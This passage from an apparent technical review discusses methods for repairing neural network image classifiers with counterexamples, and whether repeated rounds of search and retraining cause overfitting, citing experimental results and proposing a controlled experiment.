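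The network misclassified none of the 200 protected images during the successful repairs, so checking them did not reveal the decline. They came from the training set, where the network's accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.9%. Even without any protection, the network would have misclassified only about two of 200 random training images by the end. A drawdown set therefore needs many more than 200 images, and they must be images that the network never trained on.

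In another experiment, Sohn and colleagues compared Arachne with ordinary retraining on five cat images that a CIFAR-10 classifier had labelled as dogs. Both methods also used 200 correctly classified images. On 10,000 test images, retraining corrected an average of 549 mistakes and introduced 452 new ones, many of them on cars and horses. Arachne corrected an average of 106 and introduced 98. Retraining raised overall accuracy by about one percentage point, so accuracy alone would not reveal the new mistakes. Some of that improvement probably had little to do with the five cat images, because Sohn and colleagues had deliberately stopped the classifier's original training early.

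Arachne's changes were narrower. Most of the images it corrected were cats, and about half of those it newly got wrong were dogs, so it had mainly moved the boundary between the two classes. Sohn and colleagues describe this as a shift in the network's priorities rather than new learning, and recommend Arachne only as a stopgap until proper retraining is possible.

In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue that adjusting existing weights to fit a few examples rarely protects a network against adversarial attacks. Their method leaves the weights unchanged and adds a small patch network for each repaired image. When an input lies within a fixed distance of that image, the method adds the patch's output to the original network's. If the patch's training succeeds, a formal check proves that every input within that distance gets the right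 label. For inputs outside all these regions, the method chooses patches by a rule of thumb, so the proof doesn't cover unseen photographs.

### Generating a whole type of failure

Researchers can also use a few failures to identify a type of failure, then make or collect many more images of that type. *Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) does this with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and reconstructs it from them. The method slightly alters the numbers for each training image and keeps the resulting images that the classifier gets wrong. A clustering program groups similar failures, such as thin 6s that look like 1s. People label ten images from each cluster, and if more than half of those labels differ from the classifier's predictions, the whole cluster becomes a failure type with a single label.

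From each failure type, Slack and colleagues generated 256 images for fine-tuning and another 256 for testing. They also kept the original training data in the loss:

$$L(\text{original data}) + \lambda \, L(\text{generated failures})$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the network to correct the failures. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Failure types | Held-out failures, before | Held-out failures, after | Ordinary images, before | Ordinary images, after |
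|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19 | 29.1 | 96.4 | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| SVHN | 6 | 31.2 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| German traffic signs | 8 | 27.8 | 85.6 | 98.7 | 97.7 |

Forgetting was milder than with plain fine-tuning, probably because the loss function still included the original data. The one-point drop in accuracy on traffic signs is more serious than it looks, since the error rate rose from 1.3% to 2.3%. The improvement on MNIST can't be credited to the clusters, because fine-tuning on individually labelled failures also reached 99.1% on ordinary digits.

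The held-out failures are a weak test of generalization because they come from the same autoencoder and the same clusters as the fine-tuning images. Slack and colleagues kept the variation within each cluster small so that one label would fit all its images, but this also makes 99.9% easy to reach. For SVHN and traffic signs, they used only a hundredth of the cluster's natural spread, so many test images must be near-copies of training images.

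The labels are uncertain too. On SVHN images from the failure types, an average of only 66.6% of annotators chose the most popular label. The training and test images both get their labels from the cluster, so a network that learned a wrong cluster label would still score well.

### Collecting real photographs of a failure

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a tool that retrieves photographs from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images, instead of generating them. A user types a description such as "banana on kitchen countertop" and marks which results the classifier got wrong. The tool then looks for more images that match the description and resemble those failures.

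Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on 600 images, 20 from each of 30 such topics, covering six ImageNet classes. As a control, they fine-tuned the same network on 600 photographs retrieved with plain descriptions such as "an image of banana". The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test images | Before | After generic photographs | After failure topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topics, new LAION-5B images | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
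| Same topics, Google images | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| Other difficult topics, same classes | 61.0 | 65.6 | 74.7 |
| ImageNet | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |

The first two rows each used 50 images per topic. Gao and colleagues removed images from the Google set that were near-copies of the fine-tuning images. The improvement on that set was nearly as large as on LAION-5B, so the network hadn't just adapted to one collection.

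The control shows that the failures account for only part of the improvement. Fine-tuning on generic photographs of the six classes produced about half of the improvement on LAION-5B images and somewhat less than half on Google images. Choosing difficult topics added roughly another 8 to 9 points on each. It also helped with difficult topics that were absent from fine-tuning, such as curling brooms and lace sandals, so the network learned something about the classes beyond the 30 topics.

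Every topic image contained one of the six objects, so the network could have made these gains just by answering "banana" or "broom" more often. Gao and colleagues checked for this with 19 control topics where the network might wrongly name one of the six objects, such as a microwave in a kitchen or a person holding a mop. Accuracy on these topics didn't fall.

The unchanged ImageNet score is weaker evidence against forgetting. Gao and colleagues chose a very low learning rate and stopped after five steps because early experiments showed that these settings did little damage to ordinary accuracy. They also warn that smaller networks may forget more and may need original training data mixed in. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *SafeFix* that fine-tuning only on retrieved failures can reduce accuracy on images the network used to classify correctly. Gao and colleagues' results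 show that a large network trained with cautious settings can avoid this, at least over a single round.

### Editing training photographs

Xu and colleagues instead propose SafeFix, which looks for features that are rare in the data and on which the classifier does worse than average. For a classifier that decides whether a person in a photograph is wearing lipstick, these included red hair, brown skin and a sad expression. A diffusion model edits training photographs to add these features, and a vision-language model discards edits that failed or changed the correct label. Xu and colleagues then retrain the classifier from scratch on all the original photographs plus the edited ones, rather than fine-tuning it.

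Adding 1,000 edited photographs to 80,000 originals raised a ResNet-18's ordinary accuracy on the lipstick task from 90.68% to 91.69%. On ten ImageNet classes, adding 100 edited images raised it from 71.81% to 74.08%. The same numbers of images generated from a plain description of each class gave only 90.87% and 71.98%, so targeting the weak features seems to have helped.

But Xu and colleagues used the same validation photographs to find the weak features and to measure the improvement, and they report no separate test set. Part of the gain on those features may therefore come from having selected them for their low accuracy. The groups are also small. On the ten ImageNet classes, accuracy on pink objects rose from 69.90% to 74.76%, or from 72 to 77 correct answers out of 103. On the lipstick task, with 10,000 edited images, correct answers for people with red hair rose from 559 to 567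 out of 621.

The same problem affects Xu and colleagues' count of faults. On the lipstick task the count fell from ten to four, but a rare feature is classed as a fault if accuracy on it is just one point below average. For a group the size of the red-haired people, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so features can enter or leave the list by chance.

Xu and colleagues also added images of red-haired people for a different classifier, based on CLIP, whose accuracy on red hair was not low enough to count as a fault. Its accuracy on red-haired people fell by 0.81 percentage points. Yellow hair was a fault for this classifier, and adding images of yellow-haired people raised its accuracy on them by 5.14 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that adding images of a type the classifier already handles can do harm, but the fall amounts to five photographs out of 621, too few to support that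 conclusion.

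## Whether repetition itself causes the overfitting

After repairing a network once, a researcher can search it for new failures and repair it again. It is natural to suspect that the repetition is what makes a network overfit. The argument goes like this:

1. Each search finds only a few kinds of failure.
2. A network can learn to classify those images correctly without getting better at recognising the class.
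3. Later searches find more failures of the same few kinds.
4. So every further round makes the network worse on new images.

The first two steps are sometimes true. In the aircraft taxiing experiment, the sampler assigned most of its probability to one stretch of runway. In a separate study, the network that Alcorn and colleagues retrained learned 30 particular objects better than it learned their classes. Researchers have rarely measured whether later searches return to the same failures.

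Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth doesn't follow. More images of the same kind might be useless, in which case accuracy would level off rather than fall. Accuracy would fall only if the new images did harm, for example by crowding out ordinary images, carrying wrong labels, or being used in training too many times. A single large batch of counterexamples could cause all of these problems without repeated retraining.

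### What else changes from round to round

Suppose a training set has 10,000 ordinary images and each round adds 2,000 counterexamples. If earlier counterexamples stay in the set, they and the new ones make up 17% of the data after one round, 29% after two and 38% after three. If the network keeps its weights between rounds and trains for ten epochs in each, then after three rounds it has trained on the first batch of counterexamples 30 times and the third batch ten times.

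Replacing each batch with the next keeps the share at 17% and the number of passes at ten, but later training may undo earlier corrections. A third option is to restart each round from the original weights and train on all the images collected so far. The final network then gets the same training as one given all the images at once, so earlier rounds affect it only through the images they contributed.

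The size of each batch matters more when the training set is small. *Automated Detection and Structuring of Social Tipping Point Evidence* (2026) describes a text classifier that had only 90 positive examples, so each batch of synthetic texts aimed at one kind of error was a large part of its training data. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the correct labels beyond chance, rose from 0.284 to 0.337 over four rounds but dipped to 0.270 in the third. On a second test set with clearer cases, performance peaked early and then declined as later rounds concentrated on hard cases.

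### Repeated passes and wrong labels

In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) tested repeated passes over a fixed batch. They perturbed the training images once with their DeepFool attack, trained each network for five more epochs on the perturbed images alone, and then attacked it again on test images.

After five passes over the same perturbed images, fooling the MNIST networks took perturbations about 50% larger than before, and fooling one of the CIFAR-10 networks took ones about 40% larger. Thakur and colleagues did not measure this in their later experiment. Error on ordinary images fell slightly, from 1% to 0.8% for one MNIST network and from 11.5% to 11.2% for the CIFAR-10 network, so the repeated passes did no visible harm.

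Five epochs of fine-tuning on FGSM images did raise error, to 4.4% for the same MNIST network and 21.2% for the same CIFAR-10 network, and made some networks easier to fool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had set the FGSM limit high enough to fool the networks on 90% of images, which made the perturbations about five times as large as DeepFool's. To test whether size caused the harm, they repeated the fine-tuning with DeepFool perturbations multiplied by two and by three, and robustness fell.

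Their explanation is that a large perturbation can change which digit an image shows. A 1 may look like a 7 but keep the label 1, and training on it teaches the network a mistake. They illustrated this with one digit but didn't count how many labels had become wrong. The large perturbations may also have done harm just by making the images unlike ordinary ones.

Repetition itself could be harmful by increasing the share of wrong labels in each new batch. Suppose 10% of the counterexamples from the first search have wrong labels, and retraining corrects 90% of the genuine failures. Mislabelled images still count as failures whenever the network classifies them correctly. Out of every 100 original failures, nine genuine ones and ten mislabelled ones remain, so 53% of the next batch would have wrong labels. After another equally successful round, 92% would. In one large batch from the original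 network, the share would have stayed at 10%. These numbers are invented, but Guo found a similar pattern in ImageNet, where images that more networks misclassify are more likely to have wrong labels.

### Why later rounds can add variety

If the labels are right, the same arithmetic favours repetition, because later batches contain a larger share of the failures that earlier retraining didn't correct. Suppose 90% of a network's failures are buses seen from behind and 10% are buses seen from above. A single batch of 1,000 failures would contain about 100 views from above, and a batch of 500 would contain about 50. If retraining on the batch of 500 corrects 90% of the rear views but only 20% of the views from above, nearly half of the remaining failures are views from above. A second batch of 500 would then contain about 235 of them, for a total of about 285 across the two batches.

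This works only if the search can reach the remaining failures. Random sampling can, but a search that starts from old failures may keep returning to the rear views. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, suggested a way around this problem for perturbed images. They trained separate networks to produce images that a classifier would put in a chosen wrong class. To train the classifier on a changing set of failures, they proposed replacing each network that stopped fooling it with a new one aimed at another class. They did not test this training method.

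Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, trained ImageNet classifiers entirely on images from a diffusion model. Whenever accuracy on a set of real photographs stopped improving, they steered the diffusion model towards images that the classifier was unsure about, added these to the training set and continued. They measured uncertainty by entropy:

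$$H = -\sum_y p_y \log p_y$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $y$. The entropy is zero when one class gets all the probability and highest when every class gets the same amount. A correctly classified image can have high entropy, so not all of these images are counterexamples.

On 100 ImageNet classes, 400,000 images collected this way gave the same accuracy as 3 million generated in advance. On all 1,000 classes, 640,000 gave better accuracy than 13 million. Both classifiers in each comparison trained for the same number of steps, so in the 100-class comparison, the classifier with 400,000 images trained on each one about 7.5 times as often, on average, as the classifier with 3 million. The extra repetition didn't cancel the benefit of choosing better images.

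Askari-Hemmat and colleagues used the real photographs to decide when to add images, which might have inflated accuracy on those photographs. There was no sign of this in a longer run on 100 classes, where accuracy was 74.3% on those photographs and 75.0% on a separate set of real photographs.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of repeated rounds, because the images generated in advance also weren't steered towards uncertainty. Steering helped even when 130,000 images were added all at once. Too much steering lowered accuracy, probably because the most uncertain images included harmful outliers.

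The kind of image that was difficult for the classifier seemed to change during training. Early images of school buses often had unusual colours, while later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also found that earlier versions of the classifier had made fewer errors on images that were misclassified when they were added. They take this as evidence that difficulty changes over time, but selecting images because one version misclassified them would produce the same pattern.

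### More rounds or more images

In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of AI-generated images for up to three rounds and separately varied the number of images in a single round. In each round, they adjusted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce images that the current detector misclassified as photographs. A penalty kept these images close to what the generator would normally produce. They then fine-tuned the detector on these images together with its original training data.

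The table gives balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on real and generated images, averaged over seven outside test collections.

| Training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original detector | 63.5% |
| One round, 5,000 images | 75.7% |
| One round, 10,000 images | 77.3% |
| One round, 20,000 images | 78.1% |
| One round, 40,000 images | 78.9% |
| Two rounds | 79.4% |
| Three rounds | 80.1% |
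| One round, 20,000 images from three generators | 80.2% |

The first round added 14.6 points, the second 1.3 and the third 0.7. Doubling the images in a single round from 20,000 to 40,000 added 0.8 points. If each round used the standard 20,000 images, two rounds used as many as the single round of 40,000 and did 0.5 points better. At 0.8 points per doubling, a single round of 60,000 would reach about 79.4%, compared with 80.1% for three rounds.

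These differences are too small to show that separate rounds help. Cao and colleagues report no repeated runs, and changing the strength of the penalty moved the result by about two points, with no regular pattern.

They say later rounds tend to revisit similar variations, but they didn't measure the similarity. Their other experiments suggest that using only one generator limits variety. With the same number of images, one round with three generators did as well as three rounds with one. Searching against three different detectors helped much less, adding 0.7 points on average across five of the collections.

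Some of the first round's gain came from having more generated images of any kind. On the same five collections, ordinary Stable Diffusion images made from the same prompts raised balanced accuracy from 62.9% to 67.5%, while images made to fool the detector raised it to 76.0%.

Accuracy rose in every round, when it should have fallen if the argument against repetition were right. But overfitting could easily have gone undetected in this experiment. Cao and colleagues kept no held-out counterexamples and didn't report accuracy on the training images, so we can't calculate the overfitting gap. They checked accuracy on "all datasets" after every epoch to decide when to stop training. If that included the seven test collections, as it seems to, stopping early would have hidden any later decline. They also don't say whether each round's images were added to the earlier ones or replaced them, so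 we don't know how much of the training data was new.

### When new rounds prevented a decline

Bao and colleagues provide better evidence from a loop in which an image editor learns to fool a detector of edited photographs. They started with the detector after its first round and compared several ways of continuing. The table gives accuracy on their main benchmark.

| Continuation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
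| None | 72.1% |
| More training on the first round's images | 74.3% |
| New photographs, edited by the original editor | 73.7% |
| One more round, with a newly trained editor | 76.0% |
| Two more rounds, with newly trained editors | 79.5% |

With more training on the first round's images, accuracy peaked early and then declined, and the share of real photographs that the detector recognised fell from over 60% to under 50%. In this experiment, the overfitting came from continuing to train on one batch, and new rounds of images avoided it. New photographs alone weren't enough, even though the detector given them trained for longer than the one that went through all the rounds. On a second benchmark, more training on the old images reached 88.0%, slightly better than one new round at 87.6%, but two new rounds reached 92.2%.

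The effect of the second round also depended on which images it used. The successful version raised accuracy by 3.9 points. When Bao and colleagues replaced the original of each edited photograph with an unrelated real photograph, the gain shrank to 1.1 points, probably because the detector could then use other differences between the real and edited photographs. When they stopped checking that the editor had followed its instructions, accuracy fell by 5.4 points. The editor had learned to avoid detection by changing photographs less, so the detector trained on nearly untouched photographs labelled as fake and then recognised only 38.2% of real photographs.

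In the last round of the successful loop, accuracy on images from one generator family, Janus, fell from 86.5% to 73.1%, even though average accuracy over ten families rose from 90.2% to 92.8%. Bao and colleagues suggest that the harder training images no longer covered features like those of Janus images.

Their detector is a nine-billion-parameter language model that reasons in words before it answers, so an ordinary image classifier might respond differently. They don't report repeated runs either, though their gain of 7.4 points over two rounds is harder to attribute to chance than Cao and colleagues' gain of 0.5 points.

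### Shrinking gains and longer loops

Object detection has long used a similar loop called hard-negative mining, in which researchers run a detector over images, collect the background patches it mistakes for objects, and retrain it on them. *RePair* applies the idea to images and captions. Its gains shrank from round to round, but so did the number of new training pairs. Fewer new pairs can produce smaller gains even when each pair is just as useful, so shrinking gains alone aren't evidence of overfitting.

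Loops of more than a few rounds are rare. In a text experiment for *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) attacked and retrained a film review classifier 100 times. The attack searches for a short phrase that, when placed before negative reviews, makes the classifier mistake them for positive ones. Accuracy under attack rose from 3% to 33% when the training data included the original reviews, and to 49% when it included only reviews with added phrases. Accuracy on ordinary reviews went from 82.5% to about 78% in the first case and 84% in the second. Results fluctuated from round to round, but the classifier could still classify ordinary reviews after 100 rounds.

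### Whether the loop must end

Even if every round improves a network, the searches may never stop finding failures. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) ask whether a strict version of the loop must end after a finite number of rounds. In this version, an exhaustive search looks for inputs that break a stated requirement. The repair step then chooses new weights so that the network meets the requirement on every counterexample found so far while performing as well as possible.

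| Model | Permitted inputs | Search returns | Must the loop end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | Region with flat sides and corners | Worst counterexample | Yes |
| Linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons | A separate range for each input value | Worst counterexample | Yes |
| Neural networks | Bounded | Worst counterexample | Unknown |
| Neural networks | Unbounded | Worst counterexample | No |
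| Any of these | Any | Any counterexample | No |

A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs. For linear models and single ReLU neurons, the worst counterexample can always be found at a corner of the permitted region. A region has finitely many corners, so the search eventually runs out of new ones. But if each pixel of an MNIST image can vary within a fixed range, the region has $2^{784}$ corners, about $10^{236}$, so this guarantee puts little practical limit on how long the loop will take.

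Boetius and colleagues construct a small network whose counterexamples keep moving further out when the permitted inputs are unbounded, so the loop never ends. Perturbed images are bounded because they stay within a fixed distance of their sources, and the paper leaves open whether the loop always ends in that case.

The paper's simplest example shows what can go wrong if the search returns just any counterexample. A model outputs $\theta - x$ for inputs $x$ between 0 and 1, and the output must never be negative. The repair picks the value of $\theta$ closest to zero that satisfies all the counterexamples so far. The only complete repair under this rule is $\theta = 1$. Starting from $\theta = 0$, a search for the worst counterexample returns $x = 1$, and a single repair is enough. But a search may also return

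$$x_N = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{N+2}$$

in round $N$, which gives 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on. Each repair raises $\theta$ to the latest counterexample, so $\theta$ gets ever closer to 1/2 but never reaches it. The model keeps failing on every input above 1/2, no matter how many rounds there are.

This search is as narrow as in the argument against repetition, and every round finds more counterexamples of the same kind. Yet the model never gets worse, and the share of inputs on which it fails falls from nearly 100% towards 50%. Finding more counterexamples in every round therefore isn't evidence that retraining is causing overfitting.

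In practice, Boetius and colleagues found that searches that stopped at the first counterexample still led to successful repairs. For an MNIST classifier and a set of aircraft control networks, these searches tended to need more rounds but took less time overall. If a loop ends, the guarantee covers only the inputs named in the requirement. A network that resists every small perturbation of 100 chosen photographs may still do badly on others.

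### An experiment to isolate repetition

Neither Cao and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the starting network on all the images collected over several rounds at once. Doing so would show whether the rounds themselves matter or only the images they produce. A full experiment could use five groups of networks, all starting from the same weights and each receiving 12,000 extra images.

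| Group | Extra images | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary images from the generator | All at once |
| One search | Failures of the original network | All at once |
| Instalments | The same images as One search | 3,000 at a time |
| Rounds | 3,000 failures of each successive network | 3,000 at a time |
| Replay | The same images as Rounds | All at once |

Rounds and Replay use identical images, so a consistent difference between them must come from the order of training. Comparing Replay with One search measures the value of searching against updated networks, and comparing One search with Random measures the value of choosing failures. Instalments tests whether adding images gradually matters when they all come from the original network's failures.

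Every network should train for the same number of steps, with the same share of extra images in each training batch. If this allows 300,000 presentations of extra images, divided equally among the four stages, each image in Replay appears 25 times. In Rounds, the first 3,000 images appear about 52 times each and the last 3,000 about six times. This imbalance is one effect of repeated retraining, and it also occurs in Instalments. If it causes overfitting, Rounds and Instalments should both do worse than their all-at-once counterparts.

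The researcher would set aside the test objects before the first search and never use them for training. At every stage, the researcher would measure the overfitting gap and accuracy on counterexamples from the unseen objects, on ordinary images and on images from a second generator, and would run a new search of fixed length against each network. A separate set of objects would be used for early stopping. People would check a random sample of labels from each round to see whether the share of wrong labels was rising.

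The whole loop, including the searches, would need several runs with different random seeds. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, eight runs per group give a standard error of 0.5 points for the difference between two groups. That would usually be enough to detect a true difference of 1.5 points, but not one of 0.5 points, like the difference in Cao and colleagues' results.

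Running the experiment with 30 training objects and again with 300 would test the main alternative explanation, that overfitting comes from having too few objects. If repetition is the cause, Rounds should do worse than Replay on unseen objects in both runs. If too few objects are the cause, One search and Replay should also overfit with 30 objects, and all the groups should do much better with 300.
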